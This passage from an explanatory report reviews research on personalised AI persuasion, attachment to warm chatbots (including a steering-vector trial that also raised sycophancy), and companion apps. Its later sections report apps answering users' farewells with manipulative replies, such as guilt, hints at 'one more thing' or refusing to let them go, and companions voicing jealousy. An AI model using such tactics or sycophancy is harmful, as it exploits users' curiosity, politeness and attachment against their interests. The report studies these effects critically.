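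The models may also have used their information badly. Matz and colleagues planned to use complete personality profiles, but ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait, so they used a single trait instead. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 wrote for an average member of a group, which could put off a Democrat who disagrees with most other Democrats. Newer models may use such information better.

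In the one experiment here that used a recent model, the model did no better, though the tailoring was fairly clumsy. Yazan and colleagues invented a city that was considering automatic flood barriers. Experts had listed the risks and recommended setting aside a budget for them, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated.

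All four versions of the assistant used the same counterarguments. The tailored version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, a third version did both, and the neutral version did neither. The neutral version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive. The version with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one, with no significant difference between them.

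The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about floods. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the arguments, or that openly mentioning someone's background made the assistant look as if it was trying to persuade them. When they adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding references to someone's hobbies to an argument can backfire. It is weaker evidence about choosing a different argument for each person. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did this by raising different issues, since they found no difference in writing style between the tailored and untailored debates.

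### Strong opinions and weak ones

Tailoring might also work only on people who don't yet hold a firm view. Salvi and colleagues grouped their topics by how strongly people felt about them. Their earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), includes topics such as keeping the penny in circulation (weak opinions), using animals in research (medium) and considering race in college admissions (strong). Tailored GPT-4's advantage over a human was significant for weak and medium opinions but not for strong ones.

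However, each group contained only a third of the debates. For strong opinions, the odds still rose by an estimated 64.2%, with an interval from a 14.7% fall to a 216.1% rise. The overall figure of 81.2% is well within that range, so the data don't show that the effect is smaller for strong opinions. The comparison is again with a human, so the contribution of the personal data remains unclear.

The flood-barrier experiment is some evidence against this explanation. The city was invented, so nobody could have held an opinion about it and tailoring should have worked well, but tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. Strength of opinion may still matter for tailoring that goes beyond analogies, but at present it does little to explain why the studies disagree.

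### What people say and what they do

Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was. In their strictest test of matching, 320 people each saw one advert for a phone and one speech by a politician. They rated matching messages as more persuasive but were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, another paper often cited in favour of tailoring, also used ratings to test whether real Facebook adverts persuaded people with a matching personality.

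Style can also change how people feel about a speaker without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments that varied the emotional language or personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. Trust and empathy changed, but donations did not change consistently. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring and warmth affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Under every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget later rejected it. The assistant may have caused these reversals, but nobody heard the same counterarguments from another source, so it is hard to say how many people would have switched anyway.

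In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailored posts as a whole raised more money than generic ones, yet participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). A developer who relied on ratings could miss a real effect on behaviour, as well as infer one that doesn't exist.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions, which is better than measuring their ratings of the message, but they didn't measure votes or purchases. A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift that GPT-4o produced was still there, so people weren't just being polite to a chatbot.

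### Arguments from a stranger

These experiments tailored a system's arguments or how it explained them, but none tailored a persona to which the participant was already attached. Salvi and colleagues' debaters were anonymous, the iPhone adverts had no visible speaker, and participants in the flood-barrier experiment had met their cheerful, emoji-using assistant only a few minutes earlier. Trials lasting five days or four weeks at least give a bond time to form. The 0.43 percentage points is a good estimate of how much a profile adds to persuasion in a short political conversation with a stranger, but it provides very little evidence about how persuasive a request would be from a companion the user has had for three years.

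An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved one person in fifty by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 pp, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. Hackenburg and Margetts checked several groups in their GPT-4 experiment. Gender, education, party and religion made no significant difference, but tailored messages were more persuasive to people aged 46 or over than to younger people.

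A renewal reminder tailored the way these experiments tailored arguments might mention that the film service has just added a series about gardens. The widow can weigh that against the price, and it won't persuade her if she has lost interest in gardening. Her husband's voice influences her because of their decades of marriage, and a language model could use that influence without data on her age, political party or openness score.

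## Does repeated contact with a tailored system create attachment?

Attachment, whose signs include distress at separation and a wish to return, needs repeated contact, and the persuasion experiments were too short for it to develop. Two large randomised trials have studied it. One varied how warmly a model behaved towards people over four weeks, and the other varied how much information a model had about them over five days.

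The longer trial was led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested relationship-seeking, or behaviour that invites a bond. The relationship-seeking models joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and gradually disclosed more about their supposed inner lives. The researchers wanted to vary the strength of this behaviour, as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug.

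### Steering vectors

Developers normally make a model warmer by describing the desired manner in the system prompt. This is too fragile for an experiment, because a participant can undo it by asking the model to act more like a tool or a close friend. When the researchers tried such requests on models that had only been prompted, the models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers therefore used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal workings.

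A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each transform them. A steering vector is another list of the same length. It represents a direction, in this case from reserved to relationship-seeking. The software adds the vector to the activations at one layer, and the later layers work from the altered numbers. If h stands for the original activations and v for the vector, the model continues from

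h + λv

where λ is the strength. At λ = 1 the software adds one full copy of the vector, at λ = −1 it subtracts one, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

To find the vector, the team generated nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding answer to the same message. An algorithm adjusted v until adding it made the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The team used Llama 3.1, whose internals anyone can modify. The same requests to change manner now moved the model's score by less than a quarter of a point. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its coherence seemed to stay about the same.

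But the vector changed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as warmth. Between λ = −1.5 and λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Eder and colleagues found that people trust a model more when it agrees with them, so some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may come from the model agreeing with users.

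### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person talked to a model at one of five strengths, from −1 to 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated government policy. Independently of this, half had a model with memory. GPT-4o summarised their earlier conversations, and the software added the summaries to the system prompt. Of the 1,996 people who began the conversations, 1,820 reached the last session. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation, and most of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

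The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 pp |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 pp |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 pp (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 pp |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 pp |
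| Relying on the model | +2.71 pp |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 pp |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 pp |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 pp |
| Impression that AI assistants are conscious | +11.01 pp |

People became more attached to the warm models but did not find them more useful. The cold settings made Llama more reserved than it normally is, so the difference between a warm model and an ordinary one is probably smaller than these figures.

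Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people were less attached to the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, because a machine that gushes or claims to have lived a life may put people off. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. Relationship-seeking had been rising by almost a point a year on their ten-point scale, so ordinary assistants were already moving towards the level that produced the most attachment. The scores came from another AI model, and developers have since replaced many of the models scored.

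Participants' ratings can be biased towards a study's hypothesis, so the researchers also tested behaviour. After the last session, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and that they could say goodbye to their AI. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning participants more. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations than those who left immediately (65.6 against 35.9). Participants' odds of saying goodbye were also about twice those of people who had talked to the model only once.

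The goodbye test is an imperfect measure of attachment, though. On average, people said goodbye to warm and cold models in similar numbers, because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some may have been hoping that it would finally become warmer.

Attachment brought no lasting benefit. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. By the end, a warm manner made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only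 one conversation, the policy group improved and the personal group stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing personal matters was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, although they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation or month-long study.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes years after they stopped being enjoyable. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was sadness when the week's conversations ended.

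People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm models, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones. Sadness at parting, however, rose by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week, and rose faster with warmer models. The wish for future AI companionship was also higher after a month with a warm model, but a single conversation with one had no detectable effect a month later.

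The feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 percentage points a week, again more steeply with warmer models. Fading novelty is normal in a friendship and wouldn't be worrying by itself, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week. The survey asked people whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", and in the fourth week the conversations were finished for good. The increase may therefore be largely a reaction to losing the model, rather than a craving that grew each week. This would still count as attachment, since distress at separation may not appear until separation is near. At the end of the month, people still found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones. They wanted the models while liking them less than before, which is a milder effect than wanting them after they had stopped liking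 them.

Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each participant liked and wanted the model over time. Both measures rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the model more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but want it more, which the researchers treat as a possible sign that dependency is forming.

This pattern was more common among people who had a warm model than a cold one, with one extra case for every 23 people who had the warm model. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk, which here is about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. The number needed to harm fell to 11 when Kirk and colleagues compared people who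 discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who debated policy with a cold one.

A person counted as a case if their liking trended downwards and their wanting trended upwards, however slightly. Few of them would meet any clinical definition of dependence. The figure also partly restates the averages, because warm models started with higher ratings and had further to fall. Still, one extra case for every 11 people would be a lot of people in a product with hundreds of millions of users, even if only a small share became serious.

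### Five days with a model that knows the user

In Google DeepMind's trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model the user's survey answers, summaries of earlier sessions, or, in the control group, no information about the user, while keeping its manner much the same. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day on a set topic, such as boundaries or an overdue difficult conversation.

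Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and personalisation made no detectable difference. Average closeness was 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group, and it grew at about the same rate in each. People in the personalised groups noticed that the chatbot knew more about them, but this didn't make them feel closer to it. The trial was designed to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

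Personal disclosures in people's messages to the chatbot, as counted by software, increased in every group and fastest in the memory group. The memory group averaged 3.34, against 3.04 for the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). Yet people in the memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate. If the result is confirmed, a chatbot that remembers may lead users to reveal more personal information without noticing.

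After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model feels intrusive when it seems to have too much information about the user too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no stored information about users. It differed from the control only in its instructions to personalise its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording of those instructions may explain the result. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and the survey group largely caught up with the control group.

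Participants also reported how comfortable they were seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. After five days, the control and memory groups had become less comfortable with all three, while the survey group was about as comfortable as before with friends and experts. The difference between the survey and control groups was statistically significant for experts but not quite for friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of survey answers feels mechanical, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. That wouldn't explain why the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing, also became less comfortable. The topics may have contributed, since participants spent the week thinking about people who had drained or hurt them. No group did this without an AI, so the trial can't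 separate the effect of the topics from that of the chatbots.

### Why did memory do so little?

Kirk and colleagues' trial also tested memory, with a similar result. People whose model had memory were slightly more likely to see it as a friend (by 2.98 percentage points) and to feel that AI seemed conscious (by 4.53 points). But memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, and had no measurable effect on their wellbeing. Across both trials, giving the model information about the user had little effect compared with the large effect of giving it a warmer manner.

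This is surprising, because companion apps charge extra for memory, and their users treat it as part of a partner's identity. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 percentage points more personalised than those with a cold one. If warmth already makes a model seem personalised, real memory has less to add.

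The illusion can't fully explain attachment. Real memory did much more to make the model seem to remember, raising that rating from 33.0 to 83.6 out of 100, but still produced little attachment. So feeling remembered is probably not what makes people attached to a model in the first month. Feeling that the model cares may matter more, and a model can create that feeling with a few generic sentences.

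Time may also be part of the explanation. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. After that, a system has little shared history to recall, and its user could explain the important parts to a different model in an afternoon. After three years, a user who left would lose a record of private jokes and family arguments that no other system has. Memory could therefore do little to start an attachment but a lot to sustain it, though neither trial lasted long enough to test this.

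Both trials also tested only a chatbot's memory of the user. A griefbot's memory includes events the user lived through with the person it imitates, such as a honeymoon or a child's birth. Being reminded of those events probably affects people differently from being reminded of something they typed to a chatbot earlier.

### Trials of voice

Early signs suggested that a human-sounding voice might encourage attachment. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice mode, its researchers noticed users telling the model things like "This is our last day together", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day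 for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

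A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports more favorable results for voice. After adjusting for how long people used the system, it found less loneliness and less emotional dependence with either voice than with text. But a voice can change how long people talk. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison once researchers adjust for something the treatment may affect, so the unadjusted result is safer to rely on. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the study, so novelty may also have influenced their reactions.

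In the same trial, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI over the month, but only when their conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues assigned people to text with either an AI or a stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. A person's preferences can therefore change while their loneliness stays the same, and a trial that measures only wellbeing would miss this.

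We can't conclude much from this about cloned voices, because the participants heard ChatGPT's stock voices rather than the voice of someone they knew. Adding a face could also have a different effect. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing its voice or words, which would let researchers test the effect of the face separately.

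### Fitting the manner to the person

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, everyone who used a relationship-seeking model of a given strength got the same degree of warmth. Many of them became attached even though the model's manner was not tailored to them. A product can create a bond without a custom face or a detailed profile.

A system that adjusted its warmth to each user's reactions might produce more attachment than any fixed setting, because the peak at λ = 0.5 is an average that could combine people who prefer a reserved model with people who would have enjoyed the warmest one. Such a system would be a simple version of Rosenberg's adaptation loop, adjusting only warmth. Developers who tune warmth to ratings of single conversations would tend to make the model too warm, because users give those ratings when a warm manner is most appealing.

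Customisation could also affect attachment. Kirk and colleagues assigned the model's manner, whereas ChatGPT users can select Friendly or Efficient. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support above a human's only if they had chosen an AI. A second AI model judged the replies equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen an AI, so the difference came from the person. Someone who designs a companion, names it and picks its voice has made many such choices, and may respond to it more strongly than a volunteer who is assigned one.

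Emotional leverage requires both attachment and a system that uses it to change what someone believes or does. Kirk and colleagues collected data on this by having participants talk with the model once a week about moral dilemmas, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study. They are reporting the results in a separate paper. The data could show whether people who were sadder to leave a model were also easier for it to persuade.

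### Habits, and what happens after the trial

Any daily activity can become a habit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* by assigning people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. They predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and four weeks later they checked how much each group had continued. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the strongest studies suggesting AI companions harm social lives, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, had no comparison group without AI.

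The trial by Kirk and colleagues had no comparison group that did a different daily activity, such as puzzles. Sadness at parting increased whichever model participants used, and some of that may have been regret at losing a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour. But the routine can't explain why sadness differed between warm and cold models, because all participants followed the same routine.

A month is also too short to show where a habit leads. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to discuss personal struggles and stress with an AI for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 carried on as usual. After five weeks, the assigned group felt more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence on it. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of these people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), asking about problematic use, meaning use that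 is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

People who in 2024 reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had more problematic use in 2025. Using AI to manage feelings mainly explained this link, and how often people used it explained less. This was true even of people who started with practical motives, which suggests that an ordinary assistant can gradually become a companion.

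Part of the link, though, comes from overlap in the questions, because the scale for problematic use partly measures turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a way of managing feelings. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had risen.

### People the trials did not recruit

Kirk and colleagues chose their participants to resemble the British population, which is a good way to estimate the average effect on British adults. But a sample balanced on age, gender and race isn't designed to include enough recently bereaved or very isolated people to learn much about them. About a third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants. Many of the others might never have sought a relationship with a model without being paid.

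Isolated people may also react differently, because someone with no other company loses most of their conversation when the service goes offline, while someone with a full life can soon forget the chatbot. Suh and colleagues found that neither loneliness nor mental-health status reliably predicted later problematic use. That is mildly reassuring, but a study of 114 people could easily have missed a moderate effect, let alone a large effect on a few of them.

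*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Those who kept using AI for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, which the study links to less contact with other people. But only 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. The study adjusted statistically for the people who dropped out, but had no data on how they were doing. It also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so it can't establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial. Evidence of what has happened to particular users has to come from case records, because a trial with a report button and a closing debrief is designed to prevent incidents.

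A widow who talks to an imitation of her husband also differs from all these participants because her attachment began decades before the software existed. The product only has to connect to that attachment, whereas the participants had to form one with a model they had never met. The dose curve may not apply to her either. The warmest model probably put volunteers off by claiming a life and feelings that they didn't expect a machine to have, but a widow who asks for her husband's persona is asking for those claims.

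## What have companion apps done with their users' attachment?

Users of companion apps can design their own character, unlike participants in the four-week trial, who used whichever model the researchers gave them. Many users start from something missing in their lives. Of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed, 19 had considered their own emotional needs when designing their character. One woman wanted somebody who would respond to her feelings at any hour. Another, who called herself withdrawn, created a boy with the energy of "a happy little dog" who would encourage her to go out and meet people.

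Some users based their companions on people they knew. One gave her companion the name and personality of a man who had rejected her, and wrote into the prompt that the character did not like her. When she asked it whether she could be his girlfriend, it said no, and she felt rejected again. Another user missed an ex-boyfriend who had been jealous, controlling and sometimes violent, so she recreated him.

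Unmet needs weren't the interviewees' only motive. Of the 30, 21 mentioned an influencer whose posts about dating ChatGPT had drawn more than ten million views, and ten had a human partner when interviewed.

A system could learn much more about how to influence a user from a character description like these than from the profiles in the persuasion experiments. Those profiles held facts such as age and party, or someone's reasons for a political opinion. The woman who based her character on the man she wanted had told the software whose approval mattered to her and that she couldn't get it. None of the persuasion experiments gave a model this kind of information.

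Users also gave up some of their control as they became more attached. Six of the 30 eventually deleted their instructions because they wanted the character to be independent. One said that even prompting the character had come to feel like bullying. Deleting the instructions leaves more of the persona to the model's default behaviour and stored memory, both of which the company controls, so it doesn't make the character independent.

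Several companions expressed jealousy or insecurity, and users changed their behaviour in response. One man's companion went quiet whenever he mentioned going out with female friends, then said it hoped he wouldn't forget about it, which made him feel guilty. Another user's companion asked how long she would stay interested before replacing it with a more advanced AI. A third said she often found herself apologising and felt she was losing her sense of agency. The companions' behaviour resembles emotional leverage, but the interviews can't show where it came from. The model may have learned to express jealousy from romantic fiction in its training data, and some users wanted a jealous partner.

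### Keeping people from leaving

A company that sells subscriptions, extras or advertising usually earns more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps respond when a user tries to leave. People often close an app without a word, but some say goodbye as they would to a person. The researchers searched old conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and found a farewell in 11.5% of those on Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, so the most absorbed users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

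The team then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o simulated a user and exchanged four messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They opened a new account or a fresh chat each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

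PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies to users' farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none, and the other five apps averaged 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies.

An earlier version of the paper reported a rate of 43% across six apps, and that figure still appears in some accounts. It must come from different counts or a different set of apps, rather than from including Flourish, whose 200 harmless replies would lower the current rate to 31.2%. The phrase "nearly half" remains in the latest version's closing discussion, apparently left over from an earlier draft. De Freitas (2026), in a talk with the same title, put the rate at over one-third.

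The 37.4% figure includes some fairly mild replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as many human friends do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose randomly among popular characters, some of which may have been written as clingy or possessive for users who enjoy that. But the replies came after only four messages, so users were getting them by default, before the app had much information about them.

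### What the replies did to people

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid participants for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand that they would.

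| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
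| Refuses to let the user go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five replies kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. The most effective one hinted at something more: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The widely quoted 14-fold increase is in the number of messages people sent after this reply. It is the rise divided by the control figure, (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23, or about 14.7. The same calculation gives about a fivefold increase in the time people stayed.

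The multiple is so large mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no messages afterwards. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. A user who lost that much time every day would lose about eight hours a year, but the tactic would presumably stop working once they noticed that the "one more thing" was never of interest.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely. One participant, whose companion had just role-played grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others called the chatbot creepy or a weirdo.

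Participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much of the extra conversation came from each feeling, and concluded that curiosity and anger kept people talking, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Curiosity explained why the hint worked. Anger led people to write more messages and words but not to stay longer, which is consistent with people complaining quickly and then leaving.

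This analysis is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings. A follow-up experiment makes the conclusion about curiosity and enjoyment more convincing. Among 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but made no significant difference to expected enjoyment. People stayed because they wanted to know what came next. A single sentence produced something similar to the gap between wanting and liking that took weeks to appear in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

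The follow-up also varied the length of the conversation before the farewell, and the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. Its effect therefore doesn't depend on a relationship, and the experiments are better evidence that companions can exploit users' curiosity and politeness than their attachment.

Guilt may have more effect on users who already feel attached to a companion. It had no measurable effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this because guilt usually depends on an established bond. A widow who hears her late husband's voice asking her not to hang up has had that bond for decades. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's later argument that companions gain influence by appearing to need care as well as give it, which makes users feel responsible for them.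 The interviews with Chinese users contain several examples of this. An experiment with long-term users could test whether guilt keeps them talking.

A final experiment tested whether these tactics drive customers away. In it, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. An ordinary sign-off scored 45.6 out of 100. Refusing to let the user go scored 73.8 and claiming to need them scored 70.0, but the hint scored only 43.0, even though people saw it as more manipulative than the ordinary sign-off. Of the three tactics, the one that kept people longest therefore also left them least inclined to quit, and a company that tested replies purely on engagement and cancellations would probably choose it.

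It is unclear whether any company chose these replies. De Freitas and colleagues say the behaviour could come from developers' instructions, training that rewards engagement, or side effects of fine-tuning, and they don't know whether designers are aware of how common it is. Flourish let people leave, so it is possible for a companion to do so. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its business model was the reason.

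### When a company changes or withdraws a persona

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, which had become part of many users' relationships with their companions. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, attributes the change to pressure from regulators. Users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted suicide hotlines at the top of the page. According to Pang and colleagues, the backlash was part of why Replika restored the feature for existing users.

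Replika users may be unusually attached to their companions. The HBS AI Institute describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked the assistant below their human relationships. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about half of the Replika users in an earlier study by De Freitas had a romantic relationship with their companion.

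People also became attached to ChatGPT, a general assistant. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is still a lot of people, but their distress would hardly show in an average across all users. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February despite renewed protests.

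These protests show that users were attached to the model, but not that OpenAI was using that attachment. The company was trying to move people to a newer model, and their attachment got in the way. Still, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so free users who missed it had to pay to get it back. This resembles the version of the widow's renewal in which the subscription pays for her husband's voice. Charging for access need not involve manipulation, but the company can set the price knowing that no competitor sells the same thing.

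Smaller changes can hurt too. After one update, a woman told Pang and colleagues it was as if "my lover had been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face". Another said that when a platform removed voice notes, it felt as if her companion's vocal cords had been cut. Some users made up explanations to protect the relationship. One wrote a car crash and amnesia into the story so she wouldn't have to admit that the model had run out of memory.

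Others prepare for a loss by saving prompts and conversations or by keeping companions on several platforms. These precautions protect only part of the persona, because a user can copy a character's description and history to another service but not the model that produced its manner. Running the software at home protects a companion from a company's decisions but not from technical failure. One woman who had built her own lost it for a while when the files stopped working.

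Withdrawing a feature is a hard choice for developers, because a feature that comforts one user may harm another. De Freitas argues that attachment to a companion can be healthy while the companion is reliably supportive, but can turn into anxiety when it becomes inconsistent, for instance after an abrupt update. If that is right, a company that suddenly removes a harmful feature may hurt the users it is trying to protect.

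The largest withdrawal may still be to come. On 12 October, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process in the United States, to sell itself. The platform was still running, but the company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Pang and colleagues cite figures of more than 20 million monthly visits and average use of over an hour a day, both from before the company restricted minors' use.

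A sale could also give the buyer records of what millions of users told their companions. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect this information, which includes private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

### Lawsuits, complaints and a fine

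Researchers cannot ethically cause the worst harms attributed to companion apps in a trial, so much of the evidence comes from legal cases. Most of this legal evidence is one side's account, and courts have tested very little of it.

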